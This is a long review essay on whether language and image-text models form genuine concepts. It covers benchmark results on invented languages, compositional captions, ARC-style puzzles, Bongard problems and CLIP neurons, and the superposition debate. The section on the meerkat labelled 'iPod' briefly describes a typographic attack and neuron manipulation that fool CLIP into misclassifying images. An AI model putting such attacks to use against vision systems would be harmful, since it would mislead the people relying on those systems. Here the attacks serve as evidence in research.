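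This rules out echoing as a full explanation for most of the models, but it doesn't show that the stories meant anything, because a meaningless string of the listed pairs would also score well. In a second test, the models had to add an irrelevant verb after each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the instructions also required the two verbs to be unrelated in meaning, they became less similar in every model. Neighbouring verbs in normal English tend to concern the same subject, so this change goes against what the models had learned from text.

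Translating between two invented languages was the strictest test, because it had an answer key. In one language "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the other "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future, so a model that copies "-qw" turns the past into the future. A translation had to satisfy about 15 such constraints at once. Every model's output was closer to the key than random strings were, and Qwen with reasoning sometimes matched it exactly.

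A harder translation used mostly numbers and punctuation marks, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical similarity between a model's answer and the correct one was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, but only 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama. The successes are unlikely to come from memory of similar text. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 characteristic phrases from the tests and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

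They present the results as an existence proof, and the results do refute the claim that no language model can follow a described rule against the usual patterns. They also argue that this holds even for base models, but the only base model they identify, Llama, gave the weakest evidence. Much of the ability may still come from later training in following instructions. The study appeared in 2026, but its models were well behind the best of that year.

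### Who is Amber's parent's friend?

In the invented languages, the experimenters state the rule and the model applies it. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, May 2026) tests models on both stating and applying. The test describes six people who are one another's friends, enemies, parents and children, and then gives the model a phrase such as "Amber's parent's friend". The model has to name the person in one task and write the phrase's structure as a formula, friend(parent(amber)), in the other.

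Amber's friend's parent may not be the same person as Amber's parent's friend, so a model that recognised the words but not their order would often name the wrong person. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network of bare links could not handle this kind of rearrangement systematically.

With English words, however, a solver can write the formula by rearranging the words and adding brackets, without looking at the six people. Evelo and colleagues therefore added a version in which arbitrary letters stand for the people and relations, so the formula becomes x(k(h)). The table gives the average accuracy of 32 human participants and five models, calculated from the study's detailed results.

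| Task | People, two relations | Models, two relations | Models, five relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person, in English | 84.4% | 96.5% | 86.5% |
| Name the person, in letters | 81.3% | 84.0% | 55.8% |
| Write the formula, in English | 89.1% | 97.8% | 95.8% |
| Write the formula, in letters | 53.1% | 93.8% | 91.5% |

Evelo and colleagues emphasise that people and models have opposite strengths. People averaged 82.8% at naming the person and 71.1% at writing the formula, whereas models averaged 79.8% and 95.0% across all lengths of phrase. But people's lower score on formulas comes entirely from formulas in letters, which are an unusual thing to ask people to write. In English, people did slightly better at formulas than at naming. On phrases of equal length, models did better than people at all four tasks, although people took the test online and may not have tried very hard.

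The models' real weakness was naming the person in letters when the phrase was long. Further training on written reasoning seems to reduce this weakness. Two of the models share the same underlying network, Qwen2.5-32B, but only one had this training. With five relations in letters, the reasoning version named the right person 77.5% of the time, compared with 25% for the ordinary version. Evelo and colleagues connect the weakness with the argument that models lack contact with the world that words refer to. But the extra training was also text, so the improvement cannot have come from such contact, which suggests that the weakness has a different cause. Evelo and colleagues also say that reasoning may be able to fix the weakness, though they caution that this rests on one pair of models.

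As with definitions, the models were better at stating a structure than at using it, but the gap was much smaller, at least in English, where they mostly did both. All five models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

A solver can also work through a phrase about Amber's relatives one step at a time, because each relation joins only two people. Other relations join more than two things at once, such as "between", which joins three. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) tests such relations with problems from algebra, biology and chemistry. Models perform worse as a single relation joins more things, while the total number of things in a problem is a poor guide to its difficulty. This suggests that high scores on chains of two-way relations may overstate how well models handle relations that join more things.

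### From meanings to symbols

In all these tests the experimenters supply the relation, in words such as "opposite" or "parent". Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, left it for the solver to discover. In a simple example, "square" goes with three capital Cs, "rectangle" with three small ones and "circle" with two capitals. The intended answer for "oval" is two small Cs, because an oval is to a circle as a rectangle is to a square. They gave such puzzles to 194 students at Brown University, mostly undergraduates, and to several models, of which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 405B did best.

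On the basic version, none of these three models did significantly worse than people. But the pattern of letters is enough to find the answer without knowing what an oval is. When Musker and colleagues removed the words and left only the symbols, people and GPT-4 still gave the intended answer about 90% of the time, and Claude about 80%.

They therefore designed a version in which the symbols alone leave several reasonable options:

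| Word | pants | glove | torso | foot | head | shirt | hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | H # H | X # X | V | Z | M | V # V | ? |

A torso is V and a shirt is V # V, so a garment repeats the symbol of the body part it covers. The head is M, so a hat is M # M. Someone who ignores the words can see that single letters go with doubled ones, but would have to guess among four candidates and would be right 25% of the time. People and Claude both scored about 70%. GPT-4 and Llama scored about 35%, not far above guessing, even though they seemed as good as Claude on the basic version.

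Another control replaced the words with unrelated ones, such as "banana", "fireplace", "bean" and "plug", while keeping a clear pattern in the symbols. People mostly noticed that the words were no help and ignored them, so their scores fell by only about 15 percentage points compared with the basic version. GPT-4's fell by about 60 points and Claude's by about 50, although both could solve the pattern when there were no words. The models also did much worse when the rows of a puzzle were reordered, which made no difference to people. So even Claude was not solving the puzzles quite as people do, and it seems to have been less able than they were to tell when the words were unrelated.

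The second half of the study required particular facts about each thing. In one problem, a horse, a cat and a dog each get four asterisks, an ant and a bee each get six exclamation marks, a spider gets eight and a chicken gets two, and the solver must work out what a human gets. The answer is two asterisks, because the number of symbols is the number of legs and the asterisk marks a mammal. Copying the row of a closely associated animal, such as the dog, would wrongly give four. The solver has to pick out two features with no special connection to each other and ignore everything else it knows about animals.

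Claude was statistically indistinguishable from people on all four variants of this task, giving the intended answer 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 did as well as people or better when the features were categories, such as sex and generation in a family, but was right only 20% to 30% of the time when it had to match a number. Musker and colleagues found that GPT-4 also failed at a simpler task of producing the right number of characters, so the problem was probably counting and not the analogy. Newer models have replaced all three, and the best of them would presumably do better.

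These puzzles are good evidence that a model can find a relation and apply it, because neither the symbols nor the strongest associations lead to the answer. But they don't ask the model to state the relation. A tester could ask the model for its rule and then test it on a bat, which flies like a bird but is a mammal with two legs. If the model's rule is "one symbol per leg, with asterisks for mammals", it should give the bat two asterisks. If it gives two exclamation marks instead, it was not following the rule it stated, unless it has its facts about bats wrong.

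## Tests of relations shown in pictures

A caption can be wrong about a picture even if every word in it matches something in the picture. "The horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" name the same animal, plant and activity. To choose between them, a model must connect each thing to its role, which is called binding. It doesn't need binding to list what is in the picture. Researchers began testing image-text models on such captions in 2022, and most models did little better than guessing. In other tests, the model is given several pictures and must find the rule that connects them.

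### The same words in a different order

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, collected 400 sets of two photographs and two captions. The captions in a set contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model gives each caption a score for how well it fits each picture. It earns the text score if it prefers the right caption for both pictures, and the image score if it prefers the right picture for both captions. The group score requires both. If $s_{ab}$ is the score for caption $a$ with picture $b$, this means that

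$$\min(s_{11}, s_{22}) > \max(s_{12}, s_{21}).$$

Four random scores can fall in 24 different orders, and four of those orders meet the condition, so guessing succeeds one time in six.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| VinVL, the best model on the group score | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

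CLIP's scores depend on word order, but they favour the right caption only slightly more often than chance. Researchers often say that such models treat a caption as a bag of words, meaning an unordered set, but this can't be literally true. A model that ignored order would give both captions the same score for any picture, so it would never prefer the right one and would get zero on the test.

The group scores below chance have a different cause. Suppose a model scores "a mug in some grass" at 0.30 with the right picture and 0.33 with the wrong one, and "some grass in a mug" at 0.34 with the right picture and 0.26 with the wrong one. It scores the right caption higher for each picture, but it also scores the second picture higher for both captions, so it fails the image and group scores. Thrush and colleagues saw an extreme form of this with pairs of photographs from the same series, on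 which most models got a group score of zero.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a much larger test with more than 50,000 cases. One part swaps the things in a relation, so that "the horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse". Another swaps the properties of two things, so that a crouched cat and an open door become an open cat and a crouched door. In both parts, the model is given one picture and chooses between two captions. CLIP got 63% right on relations and 62% on properties, where guessing would give 50%. Another model, BLIP, got 88% right on properties but gave a probability of 81% to the grass eating the horse.

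### Why the training rewards a shortcut

If only one caption in a training batch mentions both a horse and grass, CLIP can match it with its picture using those two words alone, and learning which one eats the other would barely reduce the loss. To test how well this shortcut works, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of the captions in two standard collections and, separately, rearranged pieces of the pictures. Most models still matched pictures with captions almost as well.

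They then gave CLIP further training in which every caption had a rival with some of its words swapped. If $s^-_{ij}$ is the similarity of picture $i$ to the altered version of caption $j$, the loss for the picture becomes

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau) + \sum_j \exp(s^-_{ij}/\tau)}.$$

A model that ignores word order has $s^-_{ii} = s_{ii}$, so it can give the right caption a probability of at most one half. Its loss therefore cannot fall below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), however well it recognises horses and grass. The batches also included similar pictures, which make the words alone less informative.

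| Choice | Guessing | CLIP | CLIP after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which thing has which role | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Which thing has which property | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| True caption or one of four scrambled ones, first collection | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| True caption or one of four scrambled ones, second collection | 20% | 59% | 91% |

The gains support this account of the training. But the largest gains came on scrambled captions, such as "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair", which a reader can reject without seeing the picture.

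### What was wrong with the tests

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (*SugarCrepe*, 2023) found that this flaw was widespread. On the tests they examined, models that couldn't see the pictures beat the best image-text models. A model that knows only how words usually go together will reject a caption in which the grass eats the horse, so the association baseline is high. Hsieh and colleagues replaced the odd captions with wrong ones that sound natural, and concluded that earlier work had hugely overestimated the gains from new training methods.

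Winoground does not have this flaw, because each caption is right for one of the two pictures. A model that used only the wording would choose the same caption for both pictures and get no credit. But Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) judged in *Why is Winoground Hard?* that only 171 of the 400 sets directly test whether a model can combine the words correctly. Some of the others require understanding an idiom such as "fishing for compliments", seeing a blurry detail in the background, or knowing that a lizard is cold-blooded.

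These problems don't explain CLIP's low scores. It beat guessing on all three scores only for sets in which the captions don't really rearrange the same things, such as those involving a banana split. Diwan and colleagues also had CLIP choose among all 800 captions. The right one came first for 27% of the pictures and in the top two for 48%, roughly as expected if CLIP often found the right pair of captions and then picked one at random. Its text network could distinguish rewordings of one caption from rewordings of the other, but this didn't help it choose the right picture. The researchers therefore suspect that the main difficulty is combining the text with the picture, not understanding the text.

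Newer CLIP-style models have improved only a little. According to *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), the largest version of SigLIP 2 had a group score of 13.25% on the full set and 15.2% on the 171 better items, both below the 16.7% expected from guessing. The scoring method may partly explain these results. In the mug example, the right pairings total 0.64 and the wrong ones 0.59, so a method that compared totals would mark the model correct. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) proposes a score intended to measure models' abilities more accurately, and reports record results.

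Models that process the picture and caption together can do better. *BEiTScore* (2026) introduces two such models that consistently beat guessing, which it says many earlier models struggled to do. Chatbots that accept pictures have also improved on CLIP, though *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) reports that the gains up to GPT-4V were limited. It also reports that models often identified the right objects but swapped their roles. GPT-4V came out in 2023, so its mistakes are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

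### Right answers from unintended rules

The puzzles in ConceptARC require a model to find a relation itself, whereas in a caption-choosing test the caption already states it. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid is a changed version of the first. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". In 2023, people solved 91% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 25%, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

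Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave 480 such problems to three newer models and asked for the rule as well as the answer. They presented each problem once as rows of numbers, with a number for each colour, and once as a picture. The models could also write and run programs. The researchers sorted the stated rules into three groups: rules the puzzle's designers intended, unintended rules that still fit all the examples, and rules that don't fit them.

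In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 stated this rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the arbitrary number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer depended on which of several overlapping shapes lay at the bottom. Claude chose the colour that filled its surrounding rectangle least densely. This rule gave the right answer but was not about which shape lay underneath.

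The table's three middle columns are percentages of the right answers, and the last column is a percentage of the wrong answers. A few rules were too unclear to classify.

| Model and format | Right answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Rule that doesn't fit | Wrong answers with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, numbers | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, numbers | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 29.6% |
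| Gemini 2.5 Pro, numbers | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| o3, pictures | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 27.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, pictures | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, pictures | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 20.1% |
| People, pictures | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% | Not recorded |

The figures for people's rules leave out the 19% that the researchers couldn't classify. Claude and Gemini each solved only about 30 problems from pictures, so the breakdown of their correct answers is rough.

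When given the problems as numbers, o3 did slightly better than people did with pictures, but for more than a quarter of its right answers it stated something other than the intended rule. It gave more right answers than Claude, but each model stated the intended rule for about 57% of the problems, counting right and wrong answers together. When given pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of all the problems, Gemini for 23.5% and Claude for 14.4%. Each figure is well above the model's share of right answers, so counting only right answers makes the models look worse than they are.

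An unintended rule is more than an association. Gemini's procedure for sorting shapes is abstract and would apply to any grid, but it depends on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in the examples. This resembles a pseudoconcept, except that Gemini could describe the feature it used.

In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the model's answer followed from its stated rule. This is weaker evidence of a good fit between rule and answer than it seems, because the model gave both in the same reply. A better check would be to ask the model about new cases separately.

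### Using one rule in five ways

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, carried out this kind of check on newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 400 puzzles from ARC, the collection that inspired ConceptARC. In separate conversations, each model had to do five things with the rule behind a puzzle:

1. Write a program that carries it out.
2. Judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it.
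3. Make up a new pair that follows it.
4. Repair a pair that breaks it.
5. Work backwards from a changed grid to a possible original.

Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way. Gemini passed all five tests for 58% of them, GPT-5.4 for about 47% and Claude for 38%. No model passed all five tests for more than 8% of the 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote.

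Part of the drop is expected, because a model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44% of the time. Every model passed all five more often than its separate scores would predict if the tests were independent, presumably because some puzzles are easier than others.

The models' answers also seemed to contradict their own programs. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected here, because a correct program gives the correct answer almost by definition, so a wrong answer nearly has to disagree with it. The figure rules out the explanation that the models were consistently following a mistaken rule, but it doesn't measure how often they made mistakes.

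In the judging test, some of the false pairs came from people who had misapplied the rule or deliberately made a plausible mistake. On the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of these pairs and the other models accepted 60% to 71%, but GPT-5.4 accepted at most about 3% of any other kind of false pair. So the models often accepted pairs that looked right but broke the rule. However, some of the accepted pairs may follow a different rule that also fits the examples, and the study didn't measure how ordinary people would do.

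*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) uses ten test grids for each rule, where the original ConceptARC has three. It gives open-weight models 1,600 newly generated puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 concepts, with the grids written as numbers. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved all ten grids for 23% of the puzzles and at least one for 93%. If it had either fully grasped or fully missed each rule, both figures would have been 63%. Slips probably account for some of the difference, because a single wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong.

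Qwen did best on "centre", at 83%, and worst on "count" and "same and different", at 33% and 36%. This fits the idea that comparing things is harder for models than locating them. Qwen's internal states grouped the puzzles more by the operation they required, such as recolouring or moving something, than by concepts such as "inside". The researchers haven't yet tested whether the model uses this grouping to solve the puzzles.

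### Finding what two sets of pictures have in common

*KiVA* (2024) uses pictures of household objects and toys, which are more familiar than coloured grids, and tests changes that young children understand: a new colour, size, orientation or number. If a toy car makes a quarter turn, the solver first says what changed (the orientation), then how it changed (by a quarter turn), and finally picks the picture that shows a cup after the same change. Only the last step requires applying the change to a different object, so it comes closest to testing for a relation that holds between different things. A solver that passes the first two steps but fails the last has noticed the change but can't apply it to something new. The models tested, including GPT-4V and o1, did not solve these problems as well as people, but all of them date from 2024 or earlier.

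The Soviet computer scientist M. M. Bongard devised Bongard problems as a challenge for machine vision. Each problem shows two sets of drawings, and the solver has to state the rule that separates them, such as large shapes in one set and small shapes in the other. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) describes this as requiring two abilities, finding the rule and putting it into words.

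*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) tests finding a rule separately from using it. In one task the model receives the correct rule and sorts the drawings, and in the other it has to find the rule itself. A model that fails the first task has a problem other than finding the rule. The paper's method combines reasoning in words with short computer programs, because many Bongard rules depend on exact geometry that is hard to describe in words.

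Some later versions don't require the solver to state a rule. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver only has to say which set a new drawing belongs to, so general similarity may be enough to answer correctly. Others, such as *Bongard-RWR+* (2025), replace the drawings with realistic pictures. This tests whether a model can recognise the same concept in a different form, but the pictures also reintroduce familiar objects and settings that could mislead it.

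### The puma with five legs

A model's prior knowledge can override what a picture shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on original and edited pictures of seven subjects, including animals. The edited animals had the wrong number of legs; one puma had five. The models answered a yes-or-no question about each picture, such as whether it showed an animal with four legs. All five were right every time on the original pictures. On the edited ones, where the correct answer was always no, their accuracy averaged 25% across the seven subjects.

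This is well below the 50% expected from guessing, as expected if a strong association drew the models towards the wrong answer. When Vo and colleagues asked the models to count instead, about three quarters of the answers matched the usual number. The perfect score on ordinary pumas therefore doesn't show that the models counted. The cow on the beach poses the same problem, except that the association here is with a number. Written words can also mislead CLIP, which may identify an object by a label stuck on it.

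Removing the background from the pictures raised counting accuracy by 21 percentage points and lowered the share of answers that gave the usual number by 41 points. A natural setting may lead models to answer as if the picture showed the ordinary animal, or the fifth leg may be easier to see against a plain background. *CounterCount* (2026) studies this bias further.

The yes-or-no question cannot distinguish between a model that never detected the fifth leg and one that detected it but answered based on the usual number of legs. A better test would also use an invented animal with no usual number of legs. If a model could count that animal's legs but not those of an edited puma, the failure would have to come from what it has learned about pumas.

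### Seeing or abstracting?

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues argue that models fail many of these tests because they perceive the pictures poorly, not because they can't find rules. They had a model describe each picture in words without seeing the others, so that the description couldn't give away the rule. A model then solved the problem using both the pictures and the descriptions.

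| Test | Model | Pictures only | With its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small coloured grids | GPT-4o | 8% | 20% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| Which objects make a board light up | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for the third test instead, LLaVA's score rose to 82.5%, not far below the 93% that GPT-4o scored alone. LLaVA could therefore do most of the reasoning once a better model had described the pictures. Wang and colleagues also reviewed the models' failures and attributed about 80% of them to perception.

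That share probably overstates the role of perception. The researchers assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so if a model misread a drawing and would also have missed the rule, they counted only the misreading. The results on Bongard-LOGO suggest that this happened. When the models were given descriptions, failures of perception fell from 32 to 13 per 100 problems, but failures of reasoning rose from 6 to 14.

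Describing a picture also involves some abstraction. Calling a shape a "triangle" groups it with other triangles and leaves out its exact size and angles. The instructions helped the model decide which similarities matter by telling it to attend to features that people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. Even with this help, GPT-4o failed on four fifths of the small grids.

The ConceptARC results also suggest that scores depend heavily on perception. All three models did far worse with pictures than with numbers, and often misjudged the size of the grid. When o3 could run programs, including image-processing software, its score on pictures rose from 5.6% to 29.2%. But poor vision cannot explain the unintended rules o3 gave when it received the grids as numbers.

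A defender of the models could reply that shapes are also hard to make out in rows of numbers. People find the puzzles much harder in this form too, and a solver that can't easily make out the shapes may fall back on rules about rows and cells. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) supports this for ARC-AGI-3, a newer test of small interactive games. A model's description of the scene scored 3 points out of 28 with the usual encoding of the screen, and 25 with a simplified picture and a short text about how the objects were arranged. This comparison covered only the opening screens of two games, but the paper attributes most failures on the test to perception rather than planning.

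In a small experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits that stand for colours in ARC puzzles with ten symbols, such as "?" for 1 and "@" for 3. They kept the shapes, their arrangement and the rule the same. GPT-5.2's score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. Some of the drop may come from the way the model divides symbols into tokens. But a solver that had fully separated the rule from the marks used to display it would have scored equally well with either set, and the researchers suspect that GPT-5.2 had adapted to the digits during training.

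## Whether single neurons stand for concepts or for linked associates

When a model's answers don't show whether it used a concept, researchers can look for the concept inside the network. A single neuron is the simplest place to start, because researchers can record what makes it respond. A neuron that responded to every cow, in any form, and to nothing else would be a good candidate for the concept of a cow. Few neurons are that selective. Many respond to one thing and, more weakly, to things associated with it, and some respond to things that seem to have nothing in common.

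### The Spider-Man neuron

In 2005, neuroscientists described single neurons in the human brain that responded to photographs, drawings and the written name of a particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported similar neurons in CLIP. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". They studied only the half of CLIP that processes pictures, so the word reached the neuron as pixels. By contrast, a face neuron in InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them or to text.

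The neuron responds to both a photograph of Spider-Man and the printed word "spider", which look nothing alike, so it has the first mark of a concept, which is that it holds across surface forms. But it also responds to real spiders, spider-themed icons, and heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics. These don't form a category, since neither spiders nor Spider-Man's enemies are kinds of Spider-Man. The group looks more like Vygotsky's associative complex, in which each member is linked to a central object in its own way.

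Goh and colleagues measured such links most carefully for a Donald Trump neuron. They collected about 650 images that made it respond to different degrees and sorted them by hand. Over 90% of the images that drove it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. It responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, and its activity fell below zero for the rapper Eminem, the video game *Fortnite* and Martin Luther King. The researchers also compared photographs of 11 public figures giving speeches, and found that the response roughly followed how closely one would associate each person with Trump. They describe the neuron as representing a range of associations, with Trump himself as the strongest.

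This only partly meets the third mark, which is keeping instances apart from associates. A high enough threshold would separate Trump from Pence most of the time, but a half-hidden picture of Trump could activate the neuron as strongly as a clear one of Pence. The rest of the network would need other neurons to tell these cases apart.

Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the same part of CLIP and judged 76% of them interpretable, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several apparently unrelated things, and the researchers could not make sense of the remaining 6%. The interpretable neurons need not stand for concepts, since a neuron for "Trump and things to do with Trump" is easy to interpret.

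Neuroscientists sometimes call certain biological neurons "concept neurons". Goh and colleagues warned that using this name for neurons in CLIP might lead people to read too much into them, and preferred to think of each one as marking a topic. In its summary of the work, OpenAI describes CLIP's highest layers as organising images into "a loose semantic collection of ideas".

### The meerkat labelled "iPod"

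Because CLIP can respond to a word and a picture in the same way, text placed over an image can make it misclassify the image. Goh and colleagues laid the word "iPod" over a picture of a meerkat eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%, slightly less than "remote control". The researchers call this a typographic attack. CLIP also has a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". OpenAI's researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making this neuron respond.

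The second mark of a concept is that it applies to new cases where co-occurrence misleads, and CLIP fails badly here. The failure seems to come from the same property that gave the Spider-Man neuron the first mark. If a network counts the printed word "iPod" as evidence of an iPod, it needs some other way to recognize that a meerkat labeled "iPod" is still a meerkat. People also read the label, but they can distinguish it from the object it is attached to.

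CLIP was trained to match pictures with their text, and a picture with "iPod" written on it eight times would probably come with text about iPods. The answer is therefore a reasonable guess about the caption, though it badly misidentifies the animal.

### Unrelated things in one neuron

Polysemantic neurons raise a different problem, because the things they respond to can seem unrelated. The best-known example, in InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which have no apparent link like the one between Trump and Pence.

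Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explained how this could happen. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. Suppose a network has only two neurons and has to record whether a picture contains a cat, a car or a violin. It can give each of the three its own direction:

$$c_{\text{cat}} = (1,\,0), \qquad c_{\text{car}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad c_{\text{violin}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

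To check for a cat, a later layer takes the dot product of the network's current state with $c_{\text{cat}}$ and turns negative results into zero. If the picture shows only a cat, the three checks give 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the network identifies the cat correctly even though it represents three things with two neurons. If the picture shows a cat and a car, the state is the sum of their directions, and the checks give ½, ½ and −1, so the cat and the car each register at half strength. This works well as long as pictures rarely show more than one of the three things.

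Someone who looked only at the second neuron would see its activity rise for cars and fall for violins, and would find no connection between the two. A network with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so it can represent many more concepts per neuron.

If superposition is common, the things that share a neuron resemble Vygotsky's heap, a group with no common property. The network could still have concepts. In the example, it represents the car well, but across two neurons. Superposition is a claim about where networks represent concepts, and it gave researchers a reason to look for them with sparse autoencoders instead of examining individual neurons.

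*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can also respond to unrelated things without any superposition. A network with two neurons and only two concepts has enough neurons to give each concept its own. But if it stores the first concept as (1, 1) and the second as (1, −1), each neuron responds to both, even though the network can tell the concepts apart perfectly. Finding polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't establish that a network has run out of neurons and made concepts overlap.

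### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire proposed a third explanation, which started a dispute. He had contributed to the study of CLIP's neurons and to the early work on tangled neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and much of the field misread the evidence for superposition.

Cammarata's case begins with the standard examples. The neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published example.

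He also retrained InceptionV1 with changes to its architecture that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99% to 100%. If neurons in the original had responded to unrelated things because the network had too few neurons, a network of the same size should have had the same problem. This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for that layer, though it comes from one type of image network.

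Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron expands from one pattern to adjacent ones, and from those to others. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

This looks very much like a chain complex. "Diy" is linked to "iy" by spelling and to "do it yourself" by meaning, but "iy" and "do it yourself" are connected only through "diy". The child's word "kva" spread from ducks to coins in the same way.

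Yet the last step of the chain, from "diy" to "do it yourself", does require abstraction, because the neuron has to respond to the meaning of the phrase rather than its letters. Whether the neuron stands for a concept depends on whether it still responds to "iy" in unrelated words such as "Riyadh". If it stopped, it would be responding only to what the cases share, and no longer to an accident of spelling. Otherwise it would stand for a chain of linked associates. Cammarata's comparison with a branch suggests that it still responds to "iy", because a branch remains after it sprouts twigs.

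One neuron responding to a chain of associates doesn't mean the whole network groups things that way, however. Unlike the children sorting blocks, who had no second signal to use, a model could combine this neuron with another that responds to home repairs, and so identify the topic of doing things yourself while excluding Riyadh.

Recursive generalization therefore rules out the heap but doesn't show that a neuron stands for a concept. This is enough for Cammarata's purposes, since he wants to know whether people can understand neurons, and people can follow a chain. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. (A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction as a pole.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand about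 2% to 4%. By contrast, a project he started at OpenAI, published in 2023, found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

### How many jobs a neuron has

Researchers outside Goodfire had already found support for studying neurons directly. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's processing can be described with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. If superposition had thoroughly mixed concepts across neurons, we would expect the description to need far fewer features than neurons.

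The technical companion to Cammarata's essay followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A neuron in this model works in two steps. It reads the residual stream, which is the running representation $x$ that every layer reads and adds to, and computes its activation

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x).$$

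Training sets the vectors $g$ and $u$. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor sets the strength and sign of the neuron's response. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a vector that is the same for every input.

Tigges and colleagues first asked how many neurons matter at any moment. The model is a mixture of experts, which divides many of its neurons into groups and sends each token to only a few groups. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

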